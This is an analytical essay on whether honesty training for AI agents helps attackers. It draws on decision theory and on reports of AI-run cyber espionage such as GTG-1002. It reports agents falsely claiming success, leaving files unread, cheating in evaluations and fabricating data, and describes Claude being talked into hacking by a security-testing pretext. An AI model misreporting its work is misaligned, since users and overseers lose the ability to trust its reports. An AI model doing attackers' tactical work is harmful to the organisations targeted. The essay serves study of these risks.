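# Does making AI models more honest about their own results help attackers?

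## The terms and the argument

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now carry out long pieces of work on their own, such as writing and running programs, searching through files and operating other software. They also misreport that work fairly often, for example by claiming that a repair succeeded when it failed or by describing a test they never ran. Developers therefore train models to report their work more honestly. But according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), false claims by the company's model Claude forced a state-sponsored hacking group to check every result, and such claims remain an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If so, training models to be more honest might also help attackers.

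### Agents and their reports

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools and runs in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and picking the next action with only occasional input from a person. Definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, includes a system only if it can reliably make at least three tool calls (instructions to other software) without step-by-step guidance. The agent's user is whoever makes the initial request, and the definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) allows that user to be an AI system.

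Most agents still need some supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it performs on tests. A very capable agent can still need supervision just because nobody can rely on what it reports.

A self-report is what a model states about its own work, such as whether a task succeeded or how sure it is. Users depend on self-reports because they mostly don't watch the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes programmers who hand off a task and later decide from a summary what to accept. When a job runs over several sessions, the next agent relies on the same kind of record. In one case from the paper, a user complained that a database was missing its tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would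 now exist in time. The user discovered that this was false only by restarting the server and getting the same errors. The new code was discarding every command it was supposed to run. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

"Honest" and "accurate" are easy to run together, and the argument about attackers depends on keeping them apart. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of AI speech, gives three definitions that help:

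- an honest system states only what it believes;
- a truthful system states only what is true;
- an undeluded system believes only what is true.

Truthfulness in this sense is what a user means by an accurate report. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. An honest system can still make false statements if its beliefs are wrong. For example, an agent might mistakenly run its tests on an old copy of a program, see them pass, and honestly report that the new version works when it doesn't.

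*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses "accuracy" for having true beliefs, which *Truthful AI* calls being "undeluded". MASK treats a model's replies to neutral questions as its beliefs if they are consistent, and counts a lie when the model contradicts those beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

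Any definition of honesty depends on what a model believes, and that is its weak point. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) offers some evidence that it is meaningful to talk about a model's beliefs. Lie detectors developed elsewhere also worked on models that give false answers on censored subjects, which suggests that those models represent the truth internally and state something else. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that researchers often can't tell what, if anything, a model believes, and that honesty has no working definition in those cases.

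Calibration concerns stated confidence. A model is calibrated if, of the claims it states at probability *p*, a share *p* turn out to be true:

$$\Pr(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

A model is well calibrated if, over many claims, 70% of those it calls 70% likely turn out to be true. A model can be accurate but poorly calibrated. If an agent lists ten bugs, says it is 55% sure of each, and all ten are real, its claims were all correct but its confidence was far too low.

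Calibration can also be worthless. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the classic statement of the idea from 1982, noted that a weather forecaster could pass the test by quoting the long-run frequency of rain every single day. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, go further: there are procedures that guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of weather at all. They recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score instead. This is the average squared distance between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

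$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect. Three imaginary agents have different levels of confidence in three claims, of which A and B are true and C is false.

| Agent | A (true) | B (true) | C (false) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90% | 80% | 30% | 0.047 |
| Uniform | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| Boastful | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.327 |

For the discerning agent, the sum is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) / 3, or 0.14 / 3. The uniform agent is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns every claim a probability of two-thirds and two-thirds of its claims are true, but those probabilities don't help anyone decide which claim to throw out.

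Foster and Hart split the Brier score into the sum of two parts, calibration error and what they call refinement. Refinement measures how mixed the true and false claims are within each group that shares a stated probability. The boastful agent's score of 0.327 consists of 0.105 for calibration error and 0.222 for refinement. If its developer trained away only the boasting, it would become the uniform agent, which scores better and sounds humbler but is no more help in telling good claims from bad.

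Something close to this happens with real agents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models attempt 100 programming tasks and then had copies of the same models estimate how likely each solution was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro put the average chance of success at 77%, when the true rate was 22%. Its estimates also barely distinguished successes from failures. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate about 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a simple rescaling of the estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it didn't change their order, so a user still couldn't tell which solutions to trust. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents' stated confidence was consistently too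 high but still useful for ranking their steps.

### Outcomes and conduct

In its self-reports, a model is honest about outcomes if it truthfully says whether the work succeeded, and honest about conduct if it truthfully says how it did the work, including any shortcuts it took or rules it broke. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately or misdescribe work that went well. Of the 339 false or unsupported claims they sorted, 69% overstated success, an error about outcomes.

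In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overclaim. By their definition, an agent overclaims when it reports work that its own log shows it didn't do, even if the result is good. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and found that in 68% of runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Users have reported the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies complaints about agents, includes one from a user who found that one of 15 files had never been updated, although the agent had said it was.

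Conduct also includes breaking rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking exercises that the institute sets for models, each with a fixed scope and rules. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI's researchers asked about it afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

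An attacker presumably wants honesty about outcomes and has less use for honesty about conduct. Someone who has stolen a password needs to know whether it works, and may not much care how many instructions the model ignored. For a developer who worries about models escaping human control, conduct is at least as important, so it matters which kind of honesty a training method improves. But the two aren't fully independent, because a claim about conduct ("I tested this") is often the reader's only reason to believe a claim about the outcome. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed those defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

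### Offensive uplift

Offensive uplift is how much more harm a malicious user can do with a model than with the other means available. The comparison is the whole point of the term. A model that recites what any library book contains may produce alarming text and no uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

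where the people without the model still have search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing and a value of 5 means a fivefold gain. If people without the model can't do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) had asked a similar question about freely downloadable models under the name "marginal risk", and there the baseline could include other AI models as well as older technology. Usage is still loose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) complains that leading AI organisations contradict one another, with OpenAI, for instance, applying "uplift" to differences between versions of a model instead of differences in what people can do.

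Measuring the effect of honesty training requires a further comparison, between the same model before and after the training. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a group can complete two harmful tasks a month with ordinary tools, six with a model that often misreports its results, and seven with that model once its developer has made it more honest. Uplift rises from 3 to 3.5. The honesty training added one task a month, while the model's skill had already added four. A study that compares people who have a model with people who don't is therefore very weak evidence about honesty, even if it finds an enormous effect.

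### The argument in four premises

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue in general that many techniques for making AI systems follow their developers' goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The worry about honesty is a narrower relative of that claim, and it rests on four premises:

1. Models' reports of their results in offensive work are often false.
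2. This costs malicious users something they cannot cheaply avoid.
3. Honesty training would make reports truer in those same settings.
4. No other effect of honesty cancels the gain.

Conclusion: honesty training raises offensive uplift on balance.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. It concerns only uplift, so a developer could accept it and still think honesty training is well worth doing.

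Premise 1 is a factual claim about how often models misreport offensive work. Records of real or simulated attacks could refute it by showing that models mostly report such work correctly. Figures from ordinary programming can't settle it, because offensive work may be harder or easier to misreport. The premise could also have been true of the models of 2025 and be false of their successors.

The second premise is about checking cost, meaning the time, money or exposure needed to find out whether a reported result is real. Honest programmers certainly spend some effort on this. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a disputed claim took 4.3 further messages from the user on average and about 13 minutes of the agent's time, repairs included. Premise 2 fails if attackers have a quick and safe external check, meaning a test that doesn't rely on the model's word. It also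 fails if they would have to run the check anyway. An honest model can be mistaken, so a careful attacker might verify its results just as often as a dishonest model's.

Most of the definitions above bear on premise 3. If the false reports are sincere mistakes, a model that states only what it believes will keep making them. Training might improve honesty about conduct but leave reports of outcomes mostly unchanged. It might also lower the model's confidence in all its claims, as with the boastful agent, without making the true ones easier to tell from the false. Or it might improve reports on the training tasks but not on offensive ones. Experiments that found any of these patterns in offensive settings would count against the premise.

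Premise 4 is the hardest to test because it covers every other effect of honesty. Evidence that the same training made models refuse more harmful requests, or that honest models help defenders enough to make attacks less damaging, would weigh against it. But to refute the premise, someone would have to measure both the offsetting effect and what attackers gain from truer reports, and find that the offsetting effect is at least as large.

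## When a true report is worth something to its user

Premise 2 of the argument is that false reports harm malicious users in a way they can't easily avoid. Judging this premise requires knowing what a true report is worth to any user. Decision theory gives a fairly complete answer for a person who decides alone, and the answer doesn't depend on what that person wants.

### Blackwell's theorem

A person who maintains a program can investigate a bug report or close it. Without other information, they choose whichever option is better on average. If the report comes labeled "real" or "not real" and the maintainer knows how reliable the label is, it can't leave them worse off on average, because they can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. This reasoning doesn't depend on the maintainer's motives, so it applies equally to people with bad ones.

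The statistician David Blackwell extended the point to comparisons between more and less information. He showed that a single decision-maker who is free to ignore a signal never does worse in expectation with a more informative one. One signal is more informative than another, in this sense, if the other can be produced from it by adding random noise. Suppose somebody copies a very accurate set of labels and flips one label in ten at random. Whoever holds the accurate set could do the same flipping and then decide exactly as the holder of the noisy set would, so the accurate set is worth at least as much for any decision.

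For the exact statement, let θ be the unknown state of the world (the bug is real or it isn't), with prior probability $p(\theta)$. A signal σ produces the observation $s$ with probability $\sigma(s \mid \theta)$. The decision-maker sees $s$, picks an action $a$ from a set $A$, and receives $u(a,\theta)$. The best they can expect is

$$V(\sigma) = \sum_s \max_{a \in A} \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\sigma(s \mid \theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

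Another signal τ is a garbling of σ if there are probabilities $g(t \mid s)$, which don't depend on θ, such that

$$\tau(t \mid \theta) = \sum_s g(t \mid s)\,\sigma(s \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and } \theta$$

The theorem is that, for finitely many states and observations, τ is a garbling of σ if and only if $V(\sigma) \ge V(\tau)$ for every prior, every set of actions and every payoff $u$. This applies to attackers because the payoff $u$ can describe any aim.

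Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved the equivalence for two states, which covers a claim that is either true or false, but left the general case open. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) traces the general case to Blackwell's 1953 paper, which credited part of it to Sherman and Stein.

Honesty training doesn't automatically make a model more informative in this sense. The boastful and uniform agents from the Brier score example are equally informative because each is a garbling of the other, although only one is calibrated. A label that is always wrong is also as informative as one that is always right, if the maintainer knows to reverse it.

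### Opponents, imitators and costs

The theorem covers one person choosing alone. Extra information can hurt people whose opponents react to it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe two players who guess the colour of a hidden card, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets 2 dollars. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 dollars and the other gets nothing. Players who haven't seen the card expect 3 dollars each, because the second names the other colour. If both see the card first, both name its true colour and get 2 dollars each. A player can also lose by being the only one to learn something. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point to games where moving first is an advantage and seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

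Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that in a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, more information never hurts whoever holds it. A conflict between an attacker and a defender isn't exactly zero-sum, but it is probably close enough that the defender's reactions give little reason to expect truer reports to hurt the attacker.

Another exception arises when people learn by watching one another. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2025) models people who each see what earlier people did but not what they knew. A more informative signal can leave some of them worse off, because an action reveals only part of the knowledge behind it.

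Blackwell's theorem also treats signals as free, but real reports take time and money to produce. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran four models on six kinds of financial paperwork and estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep remaining errors within 1%. When the models stated no confidence, reviewers had nothing to sort by and would have to check everything. When the models had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share to review fell to 49%, running time rose by about a fifth, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. A further pass, in which each model checked its own output, lowered the share only to 44% and added ten seconds, bringing the running time to 2.3 times the original. Whether that pass is worthwhile depends on what the reviewer's time costs.

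### A maintainer with 100 bug reports

Suppose a maintainer receives 100 bug reports written by an AI model, as maintainers of real projects increasingly do. Each report takes an hour to check, and 20 describe real bugs. Checking them all takes 100 hours, or 5 hours for each real bug.

Now the model also labels some reports as real. It gives this label to 18 of the 20 real reports (90%) and 8 of the 80 false ones (10%). The maintainer checks only those 26 and finds 18 bugs, spending about 1.4 hours per bug found. The maintainer misses the two real bugs in the other 74 reports.

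In general, let $r$ be the share of reports that are real, $t$ the share of real ones that the labels let through, $f$ the share of false ones that they let through, and $c$ the cost of a check. Then

$$\text{cost per real bug} = c \cdot \frac{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}{r\,t}$$

Without labels, everything gets through, so $t = f = 1$ and the time per bug is $c/r$. False claims of success raise $f$. If the model labeled half of its false finds and 90% of its real ones as real, the maintainer would spend 3.2 hours per bug.

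Industry figures are similar. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 warnings that a bug-finding program had raised at the Chinese company Tencent. Only 105 were real bugs, so developers had to check about 4.1 warnings for each real bug, at 10 to 20 minutes per warning. Claude Opus 4 with a basic prompt kept 83% of the real bugs but also 74% of the false alarms, which was little improvement at 3.8 checks per real bug. Combining the same model with conventional program analysis kept 88% of the real bugs and 6% of the false alarms, or 1.2 checks per real bug. The model was judging another program's warnings, so the study shows how useful accurate labels are, but not whether a model would be as honest about its own findings.

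*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested a more cautious filter on 200 warnings, of which 40 were real, the same share as in the maintainer's pile. Using GPT-5.5, the filter removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and kept every real bug, leaving 98 warnings to inspect. Neither this filter nor the Tencent one is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. If both performed as well on the maintainer's 100 reports, the cautious filter would leave 49 reports to check and miss no bugs, while the stricter Tencent filter would leave about 22 and miss two or three bugs. If each check takes an hour, the cautious filter is better when catching a bug is worth more than about 11 hours of work.

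### Cheap checks and costly checks

Following the maintainer's labels saves 74 checks but misses two bugs, so it is worthwhile only if missing one bug is less bad than doing 37 checks. If checks take no time or money, the maintainer should check everything, and the labels are useless. If a check takes two weeks, one person would need almost four years to check all 100 reports, but one year to check the 26 that remain after following the labels.

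To put a value on the labels, suppose each real bug found is worth 20 hours of work to the project. The table shows the value of the bugs found minus the time spent on checks, if the maintainer always picks the best plan.

| Time per check | Without labels | With labels | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 398 hours (check all) | 398 hours (check all) | 0 |
| 1 hour | 300 hours (check all) | 334 hours (check 26) | 34 hours |
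| 4 hours | 0 (barely worth checking) | 256 hours (check 26) | 256 hours |
| 10 hours | 0 (check none) | 100 hours (check 26) | 100 hours |
| 20 hours | 0 (check none) | 0 (check none) | 0 |

When each check takes 10 hours, the labels make the job worth doing, whereas without them the maintainer would have abandoned it. At 20 hours the labels are useless again, because labels this unreliable still need checking and the checks take too long. If the labels were never wrong, the maintainer could act on them without checking, and they would be worth 100 hours when a check takes one hour and 400 hours when it takes four or more.

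A report is worth no more to its user than the time, money and risk of the easiest external check that would reveal the same thing, because the user could run that check instead. So in any setting, including offensive ones, honesty about outcomes is worth most where external checks are slow, expensive or risky. Premise 2 therefore fails for attackers who can check results quickly and safely.

Some checks in ordinary software work are quick, while others are slow, expensive or risky. Running a program's automatic tests may take seconds, but confirming that a rare crash is gone may take weeks of normal use. Confirming a fix for special hardware may mean renting the hardware, and trying a repair on a live server risks an outage for everyone who depends on it. Laboratory biology is also slow, since an experiment can take weeks to show whether it worked.

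Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first popular AI products because people can verify them in seconds. They expect verification to become the scarce resource as agents take on longer and more important jobs. If they are right, honest reports will be worth more to every kind of user than they were when models mostly answered questions.

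The gains from more honest reports may come suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. The worker weighs the effort of doing the task against the effort of using the system, checking its output and redoing whatever is wrong. A small change in the system's ability, or in the worker's, can switch the worker abruptly between these options. More honest reports could plausibly have the same effect, changing nothing for a while and then making it worthwhile to stop checking.

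### When a falsehood is worse than silence

Now suppose the model marks 26 reports as real at random, but the maintainer believes the labels are as good as before. On average, about 5 of the 26 are real. The maintainer closes the other 74 unread, including about 15 real bugs. If each check takes an hour and each bug found is worth 20 hours, the average net gain is 78 hours. Without labels, the maintainer would have checked all 100 reports, for a net gain of 300 hours.

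Trusting random labels therefore leaves this maintainer 222 hours worse off than having no labels, while good labels leave them only 34 hours better off. Replacing the random labels with good ones gains 256 hours, but 222 of those would also come from a model that offered no labels. This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because a maintainer who knew the labels were random would ignore them and lose nothing.

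Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, explains that people who overreact to evidence can do worse on average than if they had no information. Suppose an action gains 20 if some claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the claim is more than 60% likely. The evidence raises the probability from 50% to 56%. Someone who overreacts and reads it as 63% takes the action and loses 2 on average. Larger stakes can make that loss arbitrarily large. People who underreact miss opportunities, but on average they never do worse than with no information. A habitually suspicious user therefore loses less to a model's false claims, but also gains less when the model starts making true ones.

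Most people aren't suspicious enough of what a model tells them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, let them decline to answer, and offered them advice from a model that was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people without the advice got 28% of the questions right and reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100, while people with access to it got 10% right and reported an average confidence of 76. When the researchers paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, people got 33% right without advice and 17% with it. Ten cents is a small stake, and people with more to lose may well be more careful.

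Feedback makes it much easier for people to tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with assistants that were either always right or always wrong. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with the bad assistant 21% of the time and the good one 67% of the time. Those who got no feedback couldn't tell the two apart, and the bad assistant persuaded them 48% of the time.

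This kind of feedback is an external check, so overtrust should last longest where checks are hardest to run. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that the harder a model's output is to corroborate, the more readily people defer to it. The maintainer with the random labels would expect about seven real bugs in the first ten checks and find about two. Discovering this takes ten hours if each check takes an hour, but if each takes two weeks, it takes twenty weeks, during which the other 74 reports stay closed.

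## What AI-run cyber operations show about false results

Premises 1 and 2 are that models often misreport their offensive work and that this hurts attackers in ways they can't easily avoid. Most of the direct evidence comes from one espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described two months later. AI agents have taken part in many more attacks since then, but investigators seldom mention whether the agents reported their results truthfully.

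### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic describes the group behind the campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys) and sorted the data it found by value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations per second, a pace no human team could match. The operators mainly made the larger decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, and which data to take.

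Anthropic also found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic concluded that the group had to validate every result carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic didn't publish how many claims were false or how much time the group lost to them, so the error rate is unknown.

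Some of these claims may have been sincere mistakes. An agent may find a real password and wrongly believe that it still works, or use poor judgment and mistake public information for a secret. The fabricated data is the only clear case of reporting something that didn't exist, and Anthropic says this happened occasionally. The campaign therefore supports premise 1, at least for one company's models in 2025, but honesty training wouldn't have removed the sincere mistakes.

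### Minutes of review for hours of work

Carefully validating every result may not take people much time. In two examples from the same campaign, Anthropic describes people spending very little time on each stretch of Claude's work.

| Task | Claude's time | Operators' time | Operators' time as a share of Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3 to 4% |
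| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4 to 6% |

The last column assumes that the shortest times go together and so do the longest, which is a guess.

If the group validated results within those minutes, false results took up little of its time. In the formula from the previous section, *c* would be a few minutes of somebody's time. At ten minutes each, one person could review 48 break-in attempts in an eight-hour day, which is probably plenty for a campaign with about 30 targets.

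However, the minutes may leave out some of the validation. Anthropic describes them as time people spent reviewing findings and approving the next step, and it puts the human share of total effort at 10 to 20%, well above the shares in the table. Part of the difference was the work of setting up each operation. Another part may have been checking whether results were real, perhaps with tools that Anthropic couldn't see, since it had access only to the group's use of Claude. The group had also automated some of its checks, which took machine time instead of people's time.

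Even if the operators spent all their time dealing with false results, a perfectly honest model would have saved them at most a fifth of the total effort. That figure understates how much honesty could help a group short of skilled people. If checking took up all the operators' time, then without it the same people could have run several times as many operations. But they would still have had to do some reviewing, because they stepped in at points where an intelligence service would presumably want a person to decide even if the model were truthful, such as before an attack on a government agency.

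False results can expose an intruder as well as waste time. Trying a credential that doesn't work, for example, may alert the people who run the network. Anthropic doesn't say whether this ever happened to GTG-1002.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers were sceptical when Anthropic published its findings. Daniel Card called them "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Anthropic also did not explain why it linked the group to Beijing, according to The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks*. Without such evidence, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how autonomous the campaign was or how often Claude's claims were false.

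Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, raised an objection that bears more directly on false results. In remarks that appear in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery, stonewalling and "acid trips". If Tentler is right, the operators did more of the work than Anthropic believes, and some of that work was probably correcting Claude's errors. That would make the campaign less autonomous but would strengthen premise 2, because false results would have made more work for the group than the review times suggest.

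Companies don't usually advertise that their models fabricate results, which makes Anthropic's statement about false results slightly more credible. But the statement also reassured readers that fully autonomous attacks hadn't arrived, and Anthropic had reason to offer that reassurance.

False results probably weren't the main limit on AI-run attacks in 2025, because models often couldn't do the work at all. *AI-driven cyberattacks remain rare as models show key flaws* (Harme, 2025) describes more than 50 simulations by the security company Forescout. About half of the models failed each of two tasks in finding software flaws. On two tasks in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws, 66% failed the first and 93% failed the second. Repeating the same prompt often gave different results. If the models had been more honest, their users would mostly have learned of these failures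 sooner. GTG-1002 avoided much of this difficulty by relying on existing security tools. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos told TechRadar that the agent seemed to have replaced the person who would normally operate those tools.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

One campaign can't establish how common a problem is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

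The score adds up how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. It doesn't measure whether Claude's reports were true, so its rise doesn't show that false results had stopped getting in attackers' way. Guru and colleagues state that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A user can get a high score after building working malware and never using it, or after spending a lot of time on passwords that don't work. GTG-1002, the campaign in which Anthropic reported frequent false claims, scored the maximum of 100.

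Guru and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's detection improved over the year. Better detection may have brought in more serious cases, which could explain some of the rise without any change in attackers. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, so the 832 aren't a random sample even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

The study is more informative about what attackers asked Claude to do. Most wanted help with preparation, with 69% using it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). But from the first half of the year to the second, tool development fell by 12%, while the use of Claude to identify user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%.

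Attackers can test a program that a model writes for them, but when they send an agent into someone else's network, they know mainly what the agent reports back. As more attackers use agents this way, false reports have more chances to mislead them. Even if models had stayed as honest as they were in early 2025, their false reports would probably have become a bigger problem for attackers.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

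Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence campaigns and attempted biological misuse. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated attacks rather than just answering questions. Anthropic writes that the way GTG-1002 worked has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The table lists the five main cases. In another case, a group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' credentials.

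| Attacker | Scale | Checks on results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Monitored whether its own tools still worked undetected |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data on about 200 organisations through one breached software provider | Tested stolen credentials before using or selling them |
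| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Confirmed several new software flaws in its own laboratory |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Re-tested agents' findings before accepting them |
| GTG-50029, lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Had agents vet findings |

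Anthropic doesn't name fabrication or hallucination as a limit in any of these cases, though it included the problem in the executive summary of its November 2025 report.

Newer models may simply misreport less. Or they may misreport about as much as before, but attackers now expect it and routinely catch most false results. The checks in the table fit that second explanation well, although people also test stolen goods for ordinary commercial reasons, and criminals checked whether passwords worked long before they had AI. Anthropic also may not have been looking for false results. It set out to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of attacks, and it selected its most notable cases, which tends to leave out operations that false results ruined. Its silence on false results is therefore only weak evidence that the problem has shrunk.

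The cases also involve only Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models, so the cases can't show how truthfully the company's most capable models would report such work.

The account of GTG-10007 suggests that unconfirmed results still accumulate. One of the group's automated workflows produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings" in a month. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a working one is valuable to an espionage group. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the findings were real. Confirming flaws takes work, which the group did for other flaws in its laboratory. If most of the "possible" findings were false, checking them could have wasted considerable effort.

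Among the ShinyHunters affiliates, by contrast, checks seem to have been quick. One affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password. In another breach, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Operators like these often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI, so they should be easy to fool with a false report about what a system contains. But they could find out whether a stolen token let them in without understanding the system, so a false report about that wouldn't fool them for long.

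People still reviewed results in these operations. According to Anthropic, they also remained heavily involved in choosing targets and making money from what they found, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. This is consistent with the earlier claim that false results stand in the way of full autonomy, but it is equally consistent with attackers trusting their agents' reports and wanting to choose the victims themselves. Unlike the 2025 account, the 2026 account gives no reason for the review, so it isn't evidence that false results made the review necessary.

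### What other investigators found

Google's investigators also describe attacks with less and less human involvement. By May, their reports had described a shift from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In September they described an attacker, probably a criminal, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that they also dealt with technical problems without an operator.

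In the November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the same group wrote that attackers were increasingly going beyond basic prompts to autonomous teams of agents. Google declared that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. But at "Stage 5", the level it said attackers had reached, AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, as Mancini (2026) explains in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*. The announcement is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement a year earlier that an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks remained, though Google didn't identify false results as that obstacle.

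The speed of some recent operations leaves little time for careful human checks. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, summarises an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike into a group with links to China. By Trent's account, an operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. One person working ten hours a day would have had about 33 minutes per organisation to choose the target, give instructions, and read and check the reports. Not all of the 200 attacks succeeded, and the operator may have looked closely at only a few of them.

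In another case, an attacker using AI agents completed an intrusion in less than ten hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). Investigators at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 estimated that it would normally have required about two weeks of human work. The agents ran the techniques, assessed the results themselves and decided what to do next. False results can't have delayed this attacker by more than a few hours, but they could have taken up a large share of the total time, since nobody knows how long the same intrusion would have taken with an agent that never followed a false lead.

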